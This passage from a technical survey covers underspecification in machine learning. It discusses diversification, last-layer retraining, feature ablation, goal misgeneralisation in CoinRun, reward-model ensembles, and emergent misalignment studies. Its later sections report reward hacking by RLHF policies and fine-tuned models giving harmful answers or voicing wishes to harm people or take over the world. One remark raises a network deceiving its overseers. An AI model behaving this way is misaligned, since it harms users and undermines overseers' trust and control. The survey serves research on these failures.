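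Networks can satisfy this penalty without differing in any useful way. Suppose an image has two pixels and the second is zero in every real image. The functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, but both functions equal x₁ on every real image. Photographs have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so there are many directions, like the second pixel here, in which they don't vary.

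Teney and colleagues therefore add an on-manifold constraint, which discourages sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images. They first learn from unlabelled images how real images vary, using either principal component analysis or a small generative network. They then penalise

‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those variations. In the two-pixel example, proj turns both gradients into (1, 0), so the penalty is 1 for each function, and the pair no longer counts as a solution.

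They tested this on four-block collages like the ones where ordinary networks had used only the digit. There was one test set for each block. The table shows the accuracy of the most accurate network on each test set, averaged over the four. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Networks | Average of the best accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8 | 62.5% |
| Different gradients | 8 | 63.0% |
| Different gradients | 1,024 | 71.9% |
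| Different gradients, on-manifold | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 84.8% |
| Trained on labelled data from each test distribution | – | 85.5% |

Without the on-manifold constraint, the networks mostly relied on one or a few isolated pixels. Fine-tuning drops the penalties and trains each network on only the pixels it was most sensitive to. The method no longer worked well with more than 24 networks. That fits the theory, because the collages vary in about 24 independent ways, and such a space has at most 24 directions that are all at right angles to each other.

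For the tumour dataset Camelyon17, the researchers kept the features of one trained network fixed and fitted 12 linear classifiers to them. ERM's accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4%. The best of the 12 classifiers reached 74.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.6% with the on-manifold constraint added. Fine-tuning and combining the best classifiers raised accuracy to 82.5%. The original network had therefore extracted features that work at the new hospital, but its final layer used them poorly.

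### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Two other methods compare predictions instead of gradients. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Every head must fit the training labels. On unlabelled images from the new domain, DivDis penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Another term in the loss keeps each head from making the same prediction for every new image.

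Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM network. In a task with two labels, the second also fits the training data but has the penalty

−log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

on each unlabelled image, where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for each label. The bracket is the probability that the networks give different answers, so their method, D-BAT, rewards complete disagreement.

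The two penalties favour different predictors. Suppose colour always matches the digit in training, the first predictor follows colour, and both labels are equally common. We would like the second to follow the digit. How well that rule satisfies each penalty depends on the unlabelled images:

| Unlabelled images on which colour matches the digit's label | Disagreement between the two rules | Mutual information |
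|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

D-BAT's penalty suits the first row and DivDis's the third. In the first row, the digit rule always gives the opposite of the colour rule's answer, so their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves this match between penalty and mixture for a simple linear task and reports the same pattern on images that join a digit to a vehicle. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 points when the mixture differed from the one that suited the method best. A user cannot easily check the mixture in advance, because measuring it requires the labels that the new images lack.

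Suitable unlabelled data can improve accuracy substantially. Lee and colleagues removed every image with a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training set but used unlabelled images that included all four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. The better member of that ensemble reached only 36.0%, because both members relied on the background.

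Pagliardini and colleagues also tested what happens when the unlabelled images do not come from the test distribution:

| Task | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with a digit as shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, with a digit as shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

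In the second row, the images from elsewhere showed frogs, cats and other things, but none of the cars and trucks in the task, and most of the gain disappeared. On Camelyon17, D-BAT kept about two thirds of its gain with images from a different hospital, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot get images from the hospital where they will use the model. On Office-Home, which has no deliberately added shortcut, a single D-BAT network was at most 0.7 points better than ERM.

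Training for disagreement can also produce a useless second network. If the new slides have a recognisable stain, the second network can copy the first one's predictions on familiar stains and reverse them on the new stain. It then fits the training data and disagrees with the first network on the new slides without learning anything more about tumours. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

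These methods are also meant for underspecified tasks, not for structural conflict. In the original Colored MNIST, a model that follows the digit scores ten points lower in training accuracy than one that follows the colour, so requiring a model to fit the training labels well discourages it from using the intended rule.

### Choosing among the candidates

A few labels from the new domain can often identify the intended predictor when several have the same ID accuracy and ID validation therefore cannot separate them. In a task with two labels, exactly one of two predictors is right whenever they disagree. If the better one is right on 90% of these disagreements, labelling one such example identifies it with 90% probability. Taking the majority over three examples raises this to 97%, and over five to 99%.

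It helps to label images on which the candidates disagree. If they disagree on only 5% of images, random labelling yields about one useful label in 20. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by disagreement and request labels for the top few, usually 16. On one dataset, a single label was enough. *REALITrees* (2026) applies the same principle to small decision trees, with the advantage that it can list every tree with near-optimal accuracy instead of relying on training to find a varied sample.

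A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels, but only if they know what the task is about. Lee and colleagues produced heat maps of the image regions that each head used. In the images of digits and vehicles, the map for one head highlighted the digit and the map for the other highlighted the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the second head.

Labels from a third domain are less reliable for choosing a classifier than labels from the test domain. Teney and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on Camelyon17's validation hospital was typically not the best on its test hospital. Accuracy on 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

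Training more candidates does not guarantee that a good one is among them. Suppose two new images both have the true label 0. Three predictors that answer (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) agree pairwise on at most one image, yet none gets more than one right. More generally, Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new images, there can be 2n − 1 predictors that all fit the training data and agree pairwise on at most half the new images, with none better than chance.

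Diversification therefore works only because networks already tend to learn sensible features. Benoit and colleagues found that going from two candidates to five brought no meaningful improvement, and in one case the best candidate stayed at 57.1%.

### Group labels and a small balanced set

If people know the spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, they can label it. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on this dataset, uses these labels to minimise the loss in the worst group:

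min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g].

This requires a group label for every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues found a less demanding way to use group labels, based on what ERM networks had already learned. Their network trained on the standard Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the others had learned to recognise birds almost as well but were giving the background too much weight.

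Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces the network's last layer with one fitted to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The table compares DFR with other methods on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for training images that probably belong to small groups, and SSA uses the known group labels to guess the missing ones.

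| Method | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| JTT | Choosing settings on validation data | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| SSA | Training and choosing settings on validation data | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Group DRO | Training on all the training data, choosing settings on validation data | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| DFR | Retraining the last layer and choosing settings on validation data | 92.9% | 94.2% |

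The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it measures ID accuracy. DFR lowers this average by about four points while raising accuracy in the worst group by 18 points.

Retraining the last layer can help even when the new data is not balanced, but the improvement still seems to depend on information that the training data lacks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped a great deal when the held-out data had a more even mix of groups than the training data, but did not improve on ERM when the mix was the same. These results did not support their initial suspicion that retraining helps because the network has not already fitted the held-out images.

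They also explain the success of a variant called AFR, which uses no group labels when it retrains. AFR weights each held-out example in proportion to

β_y · exp(−γ p̂),

where p̂ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label, β_y compensates for the size of the class, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 has about 37 times the weight of one from the same class with p̂ = 0.95. In Waterbirds, the examples with low p̂ are mostly birds on the wrong background, so the weights roughly balance the groups. If the held-out data contained no mismatched backgrounds at all, no weighting could create them.

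Balancing the known groups may not remove every spurious feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports results for photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious feature is a patch in some pictures. DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch dropped significantly, so part of the gain came with more false alarms. A higher score in the worst group is therefore only indirect evidence that the network has stopped using the patch.

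### Counterfactual examples

People can also create the missing combinations by making counterfactual examples, which are copies of training examples edited to change the correct label and leave the rest the same. In Waterbirds, an editor could replace each bird with one of the other class and keep the background. Adding one such copy for every training image would make each background appear equally often with both labels, reducing the agreement between background and label from 95% to 50%.

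Edits to text are less complete. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that such edits can strengthen other spurious correlations. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a second sentence contradicts the first. The word "not" appears in 100 second sentences, and 60 of those are contradictions. Editors then create 200 new contradictions by inserting "not". Now 260 of the 300 sentences with "not" are contradictions, so the share has risen from 60% to 87%. Each edit is correct, but a model trained on them learns the shortcut that negation means contradiction.

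Editing one intended feature can also hide the relevance of another. If an edit changes only the verb, the two copies have the same numbers but different labels. In that pair, the numbers look as irrelevant as the background, although they determine the label in other sentences.

Editing examples may not be worth the effort even when nothing goes wrong. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited sentence pairs improved generalisation, but adding a similar number of ordinary, newly written pairs did just as well. The edited pairs also sometimes made models less robust to challenging examples. The improvement in generalisation was associated with a greater variety of phrases in the training data. Edited examples may be more useful for testing than for training, because an expert can design them to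 check for a particular shortcut.

### Judging a network's internal features

All the methods so far need examples that separate the intended feature from the spurious one, or at least unlabelled examples in which the two can differ. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such examples. Their task was to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier of profession and a classifier of gender give identical answers on all the available data, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them on it.

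Their method, SHIFT, looks at how the classifier reaches its answers:

1. Train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous data, and keep the most important ones.
3. Have a person look at text that activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
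4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same ambiguous data.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Of the 67 features that mattered most, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

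| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained again on the ambiguous data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third classifier was trained without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, yet it nearly matched the one trained on balanced data. A person supplied the missing information by deciding that gender was irrelevant. This worked only because the features were understandable. When the researchers tried the same thing with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them.

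Other researchers have automated or scaled up the judging. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and improved a biased classifier built on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger network. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers judged 1,160 features of an image classifier, five for each of 232 classes, and considered 160 of them spurious. The workers saw heat maps, which are good for revealing reliance on a background but probably not reliance on properties that have no particular place in the image, such as gender.

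It is also possible to remove an unwanted concept while the model is learning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues find directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. If v is such a direction with length 1, they replace the activity h with

h − (v·h)v

throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task from other concepts. This reduced reliance on spurious cues even when they were present in all the fine-tuning data. For models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can make them behave badly in unrelated conversations, it cut the number of bad responses by a factor of ten. It does not always work, however. On a task made from pairs of multiple-choice questions, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), an earlier version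 of the work, reports success in 10 of 16 cases.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) replaces the human judge with a stability test. It keeps only the parts of a network that remain important when the dataset changes slightly, and those parts transferred to unusual photographs much better than parts chosen in the standard way. The discarded neurons often responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as the wrist under a watch. But if every watch in the data were on a wrist, neurons that respond to wrists would also pass the test, and only someone who knew what a watch is could reject them.

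Human judgement has a similar limit when features are less obvious. Most people can recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns, but they would find it much harder to tell a feature that responds to signs of disease from one that responds to signs that a doctor already suspected the disease.

### Comparing methods that receive different information

Results for these methods often appear in the same table, although the methods have not received the same extra information. Lee and colleagues show how much this affects results by comparing settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, with settings chosen by average accuracy, which does not. LfF gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. All figures are worst-group test accuracies.

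| Dataset | Settings chosen | LfF | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | With group labels | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Without group labels | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | With group labels | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | Without group labels | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

JTT works without group labels in training, but most of its advantage depends on having them for validation. Without validation labels, its 62.5% on Waterbirds is lower than ERM's 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. The ranking of JTT and DivDis reverses on both datasets when the group labels are removed.

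This comparison is not quite equal either, because DivDis also receives unlabelled images from the target distribution and labels for a few of them. Lee and colleagues' finding that DivDis with four labels from the new domain beat DFR with 128 has the same problem, because DFR did not use the unlabelled images. Their comparison on Camelyon17 is fairer, since the other methods could use unlabelled slides too. DivDis reached 90.4%, and the best other method 86.7%.

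Choosing the best candidate with test labels is another form of help. Teney and colleagues do this openly, to assess the candidates separately from the method of choosing, but it gives diversification an advantage over a single ERM network. ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 runs will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. That would raise ERM's accuracy from 70.3% to about 81%, close to the 82.5% from diversification. The diversified classifiers take much less computation to train, since they share one fixed network. But the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from having varied candidates and a good way to choose among them, however the variety is produced.

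A fair comparison would give every method the same budget, such as 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images from the new hospital, to be used in whatever way suits that method best. The simplest baseline would be ERM with the 100 labelled images added to its training data. Setting the budget in money would be even more informative, because a biopsy costs far more than labelling the background of a Waterbirds image.

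### Whether broad pretraining supplies what is missing

Most of these experiments start from a pretrained network, and pretraining clearly helps. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and they could recognise the birds even after training on images in which the background always matched the bird. But they still used the background. Pythia-70M had features for both profession and gender, but the classifier built on it relied mostly on gender. In both cases the network already had the intended feature, and nothing in the new training data favoured it over the spurious one.

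The choice of pretrained model can also change which feature the classifier relies on. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with many combinations of architecture and pretraining. The gap between the best and second-best model was 10 to 20 points, and no model was best on both Waterbirds and Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these results, and the third-best model on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

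They also built a case where the best architecture depends on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet-18. With another set and the same training images, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. So a network's built-in preference helps only if it suits the task and the data, and a user needs labelled examples from the new domain to find out whether it does.

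The case for pretraining is stronger when a model understands instructions. Someone who wants to separate biographies of professors from those of nurses can ask a large language model for each person's profession. If all the professors in the training data are male and all the nurses are female, the data doesn't show whether to classify by profession or gender, but the word "profession" does. The model can distinguish the two because it has learned from an enormous amount of other text in which they vary separately. For tasks that people can describe in ordinary words, this is probably the easiest remedy.

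A model may not follow the instruction it is given. A radiologist can tell a vision-language model to ignore chest drains when it looks for a collapsed lung, but if its training images nearly always showed the two together, the drain may still affect its answer. Testing for this requires X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain.

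## Reward models and learned goals as underspecified tasks

An instruction can specify which feature matters, but many systems have to learn their goal from scores on their behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. An agent could pursue any of several goals and get the same reward in training, just as shape and colour can predict the same labels.

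### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced *CoinRun*, a simple video game, to test how agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so an agent that tries to get the coin and an agent that tries to reach the end earn the same reward on every level.

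In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability.

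Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent follows an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

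The share of coins collected can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, probably because many coins lie on the way to the end.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped more. At 2%, an agent that ignores the coin loses little reward. If it still runs into randomly placed coins about half the time, it misses only 1% of all coins in training. In Waterbirds, by contrast, ERM still relied on the background when 5% of the photographs had mismatched backgrounds. One possible reason is that a network can memorise 240 unusual photographs but not the exceptions in a huge supply of generated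 levels.

The training levels do not have to include every coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins in the rest of it. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese, needed more variety. When the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training, the agent used the corner as a guide, and it continued to do so until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

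In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and the agent usually followed colour, as the image classifiers in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments did.

One agent can learn two different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest predictions when the character stood at the wall where the level ends, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned to value the wall. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor moved the character straight through it in all 114 trials that got that far, which showed that the actor had learned to move right.

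The misgeneralisation was consistent across random seeds, so retraining with a different seed would not have revealed the ambiguity. The reward was correct, however, and more varied levels solved most of the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with goal misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers want. Misspecification is closer to structural conflict, because the behaviour that earns the most reward is not the intended behaviour.

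### A benchmark that is ambiguous on purpose

Most benchmarks have one correct answer for each test example, even if the training data does not determine it. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, in which each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the task could be to recognise expressions or to read text. HappyFaces requires a method to produce two classifiers, one for each possible task.

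It also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of these conflicting images. The two classifiers are scored on images with equal numbers of all four combinations. An average of 75% is easy to reach, because if both classifiers classify by the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%.

Lower mix rates are harder because fewer images show one feature without the other. The diversification method DivDis, for example, tends to work best at about 50%. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method at a mix rate of 10%.

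One reader objected that the task is a clustering problem, because a method could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled images, and derive both classifiers from the groups. The objection has some force, since the rules specify exactly two features with two values each, whereas someone training a pneumonia detector does not know how many features could explain the labels. HappyFaces therefore tests whether a method can separate two explanations, but not whether it can discover how many there are.

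### Reward models

For a chatbot, nobody can write down a reward as simple as a coin. Developers instead collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The usual model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

With a difference of 1 between the scores, for example, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

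The score can guide a language model, called the policy, in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(policy, original policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and λ sets the penalty for moving. Both procedures favour answers with unusually high scores, and some of those answers are unlike any that people rated. So using a reward model changes the distribution of its inputs, even if the users and their prompts stay the same.

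To test how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained a T5 language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy on held-out preferences was only 0.8 percentage points for summaries of Reddit posts (mean 71.4%) and 0.6 points for helpful dialogue (mean 69.2%).

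But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 could be equally good. However, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that chose them did, and larger models did not close this gap. During RLHF on the summaries, agreement between reward models fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, especially when the penalty was weak. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, as the copies of BERT did on gender stereotypes.

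### What ensembles of reward models fix

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Write the score from model m as

r_m = r* + b + e_m,

where r* is the true quality of the answer, b is an error that all the models share, and e_m is an error of model m alone. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five models divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. The shared error b does not change.

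Other ways of combining scores face a technical obstacle. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt does not change the preferences it predicts, so preference data cannot determine the constant. This ambiguity is harmless for a single model, but it makes the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues removed it with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

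One study compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed. A larger reward model compared the summaries they chose with summaries from the original policy. On average, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with ensembles that did not. The larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' results.

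The ensembles did not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

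The preference data contained too few very long summaries to show where the benefit of length ends, and the reward models extended the trend to those lengths. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the average reward, which includes any error the members share. Adding more seeds therefore cannot replace ratings of very long summaries.

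Rankings on reward model benchmarks carry over better to some uses than to others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. For RLHF, it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that even a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse in RLHF than less accurate ones if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes. The policy then has little to learn from, which is a problem of optimisation rather than ambiguity.

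### Narrow fine-tuning and behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one kind of task leaves its intended behaviour on others largely unspecified. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("act against the user") would produce the code in the training data.

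According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, while 48 preregistered questions gave 6%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 new prompts and two seeds for each open model. The table shows how much lower the model trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code, on an alignment scale from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

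| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 are consistently susceptible, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That count depends heavily on the significance test. Llama's average over the two seeds is larger than Qwen3-235B's, but only Qwen3-235B counts as consistent.

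The choice of training data matters at least as much as model size. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, trained on harmful data other than insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed only the format of the examples, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the examples were written as code instead of advice or chat. This helps explain why insecure code had so little effect on the smaller models.

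Seeds can also change the result of fine-tuning on ordinary data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in the generated answers contributed to this gap.

### Is there a narrow solution?

Emergent misalignment is a case of underspecification only if some model does the narrow task equally well and behaves normally elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein found models that come close. They saved copies during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had learned at least 90% of the task. With one DeepSeek-V3.1 seed, that copy was from step 8 of 40 and had learned 93.3% of the task. Training GPT-4o at a much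 lower learning rate kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They trained one model on one dataset of risky financial advice, using 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour outside that dataset at the same or a lower training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment grew as the loss fell.

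The two results are compatible, because task performance can level off while the loss keeps falling. An early copy may write insecure code almost as reliably as the final one but assign lower probabilities to the exact training answers. Whether both belong to F*, the set of near-optimal predictors, depends on how error is measured and on the tolerance ε. *Follow the Gradient* also describes earlier work in which the broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was more stable. If the broad solution does have the lower loss, choosing the copy with the lowest validation loss would favour the misaligned model.

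Restricting which layers can change gives better evidence of a narrow solution. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one topic and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. After the rescaling used for accuracy on the line, the two rates lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.97 for medical and DIY advice across models and training settings. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line.

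Training only three layers changed the slope, to 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose 10% of DIY answers are unsafe when half of the medical answers are. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the DIY rate rises to 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. Models with the same rate on the training topic can therefore behave differently on other topics. The method did not work for excessive flattery, which spread to other topics almost completely whichever layers they trained.

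The pooled line also hides some differences between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted unsafe behaviour for a model left out of the fit, the median R² was only 0.67. For one pair of topics, OLMo-3's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

Surface features can mislead researchers here as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first misaligned a model with risky financial advice and then retrained it on safe advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, so the apparent realignment had depended on the difference in length as well as the difference in safety.

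### Is inner alignment a worry about underspecification?

Inner alignment is the question of whether a system has learned the goal that its training rewarded. Rohin Shah thinks concerns about inner alignment are mainly about underspecification, not distribution shift in general. On this view, reward can only rule out goals that lead to worse behaviour in training. If several goals remain, the network's inductive biases determine which one it learns, and its behaviour in a new environment reveals which one that was. A new environment can also make an agent clumsy, but that would not give it a different goal.

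CoinRun fits this view well. Langosco and colleagues describe the task as underspecified, and a little variety that separated the two goals was enough to change what the agents learned. They also note that a trained network might carry out its own search for ways to achieve a goal, and could then behave badly during training too, for instance by deceiving its overseers. The view does not fully cover this concern.

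An optimist about pretrained models could reply that CoinRun is a poor guide to them. Its agents learned everything from the game, so they had no way to learn that coins are the sort of thing people want. A large language model has already learned a great deal about what people want, so it should favour a sensible goal over a strange one when its training data fits both. The comparison with insecure code for teaching supports this, because giving a harmless reason in the request was enough to prevent the broad change. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite a study in which training for truthfulness on some topics improved accuracy on others, which is the kind of broad generalisation developers hope for.

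Emergent misalignment shows that such a preference can also work against the developer. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write insecure code for a security test wants it to learn only that, but the model may generalise to a harmful character from its pretraining data. Pretraining influences where the behaviour spreads, so the outcome is partly predictable from the original model. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test prompt and the training prompts in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the training prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, although they chose the best layer for each.

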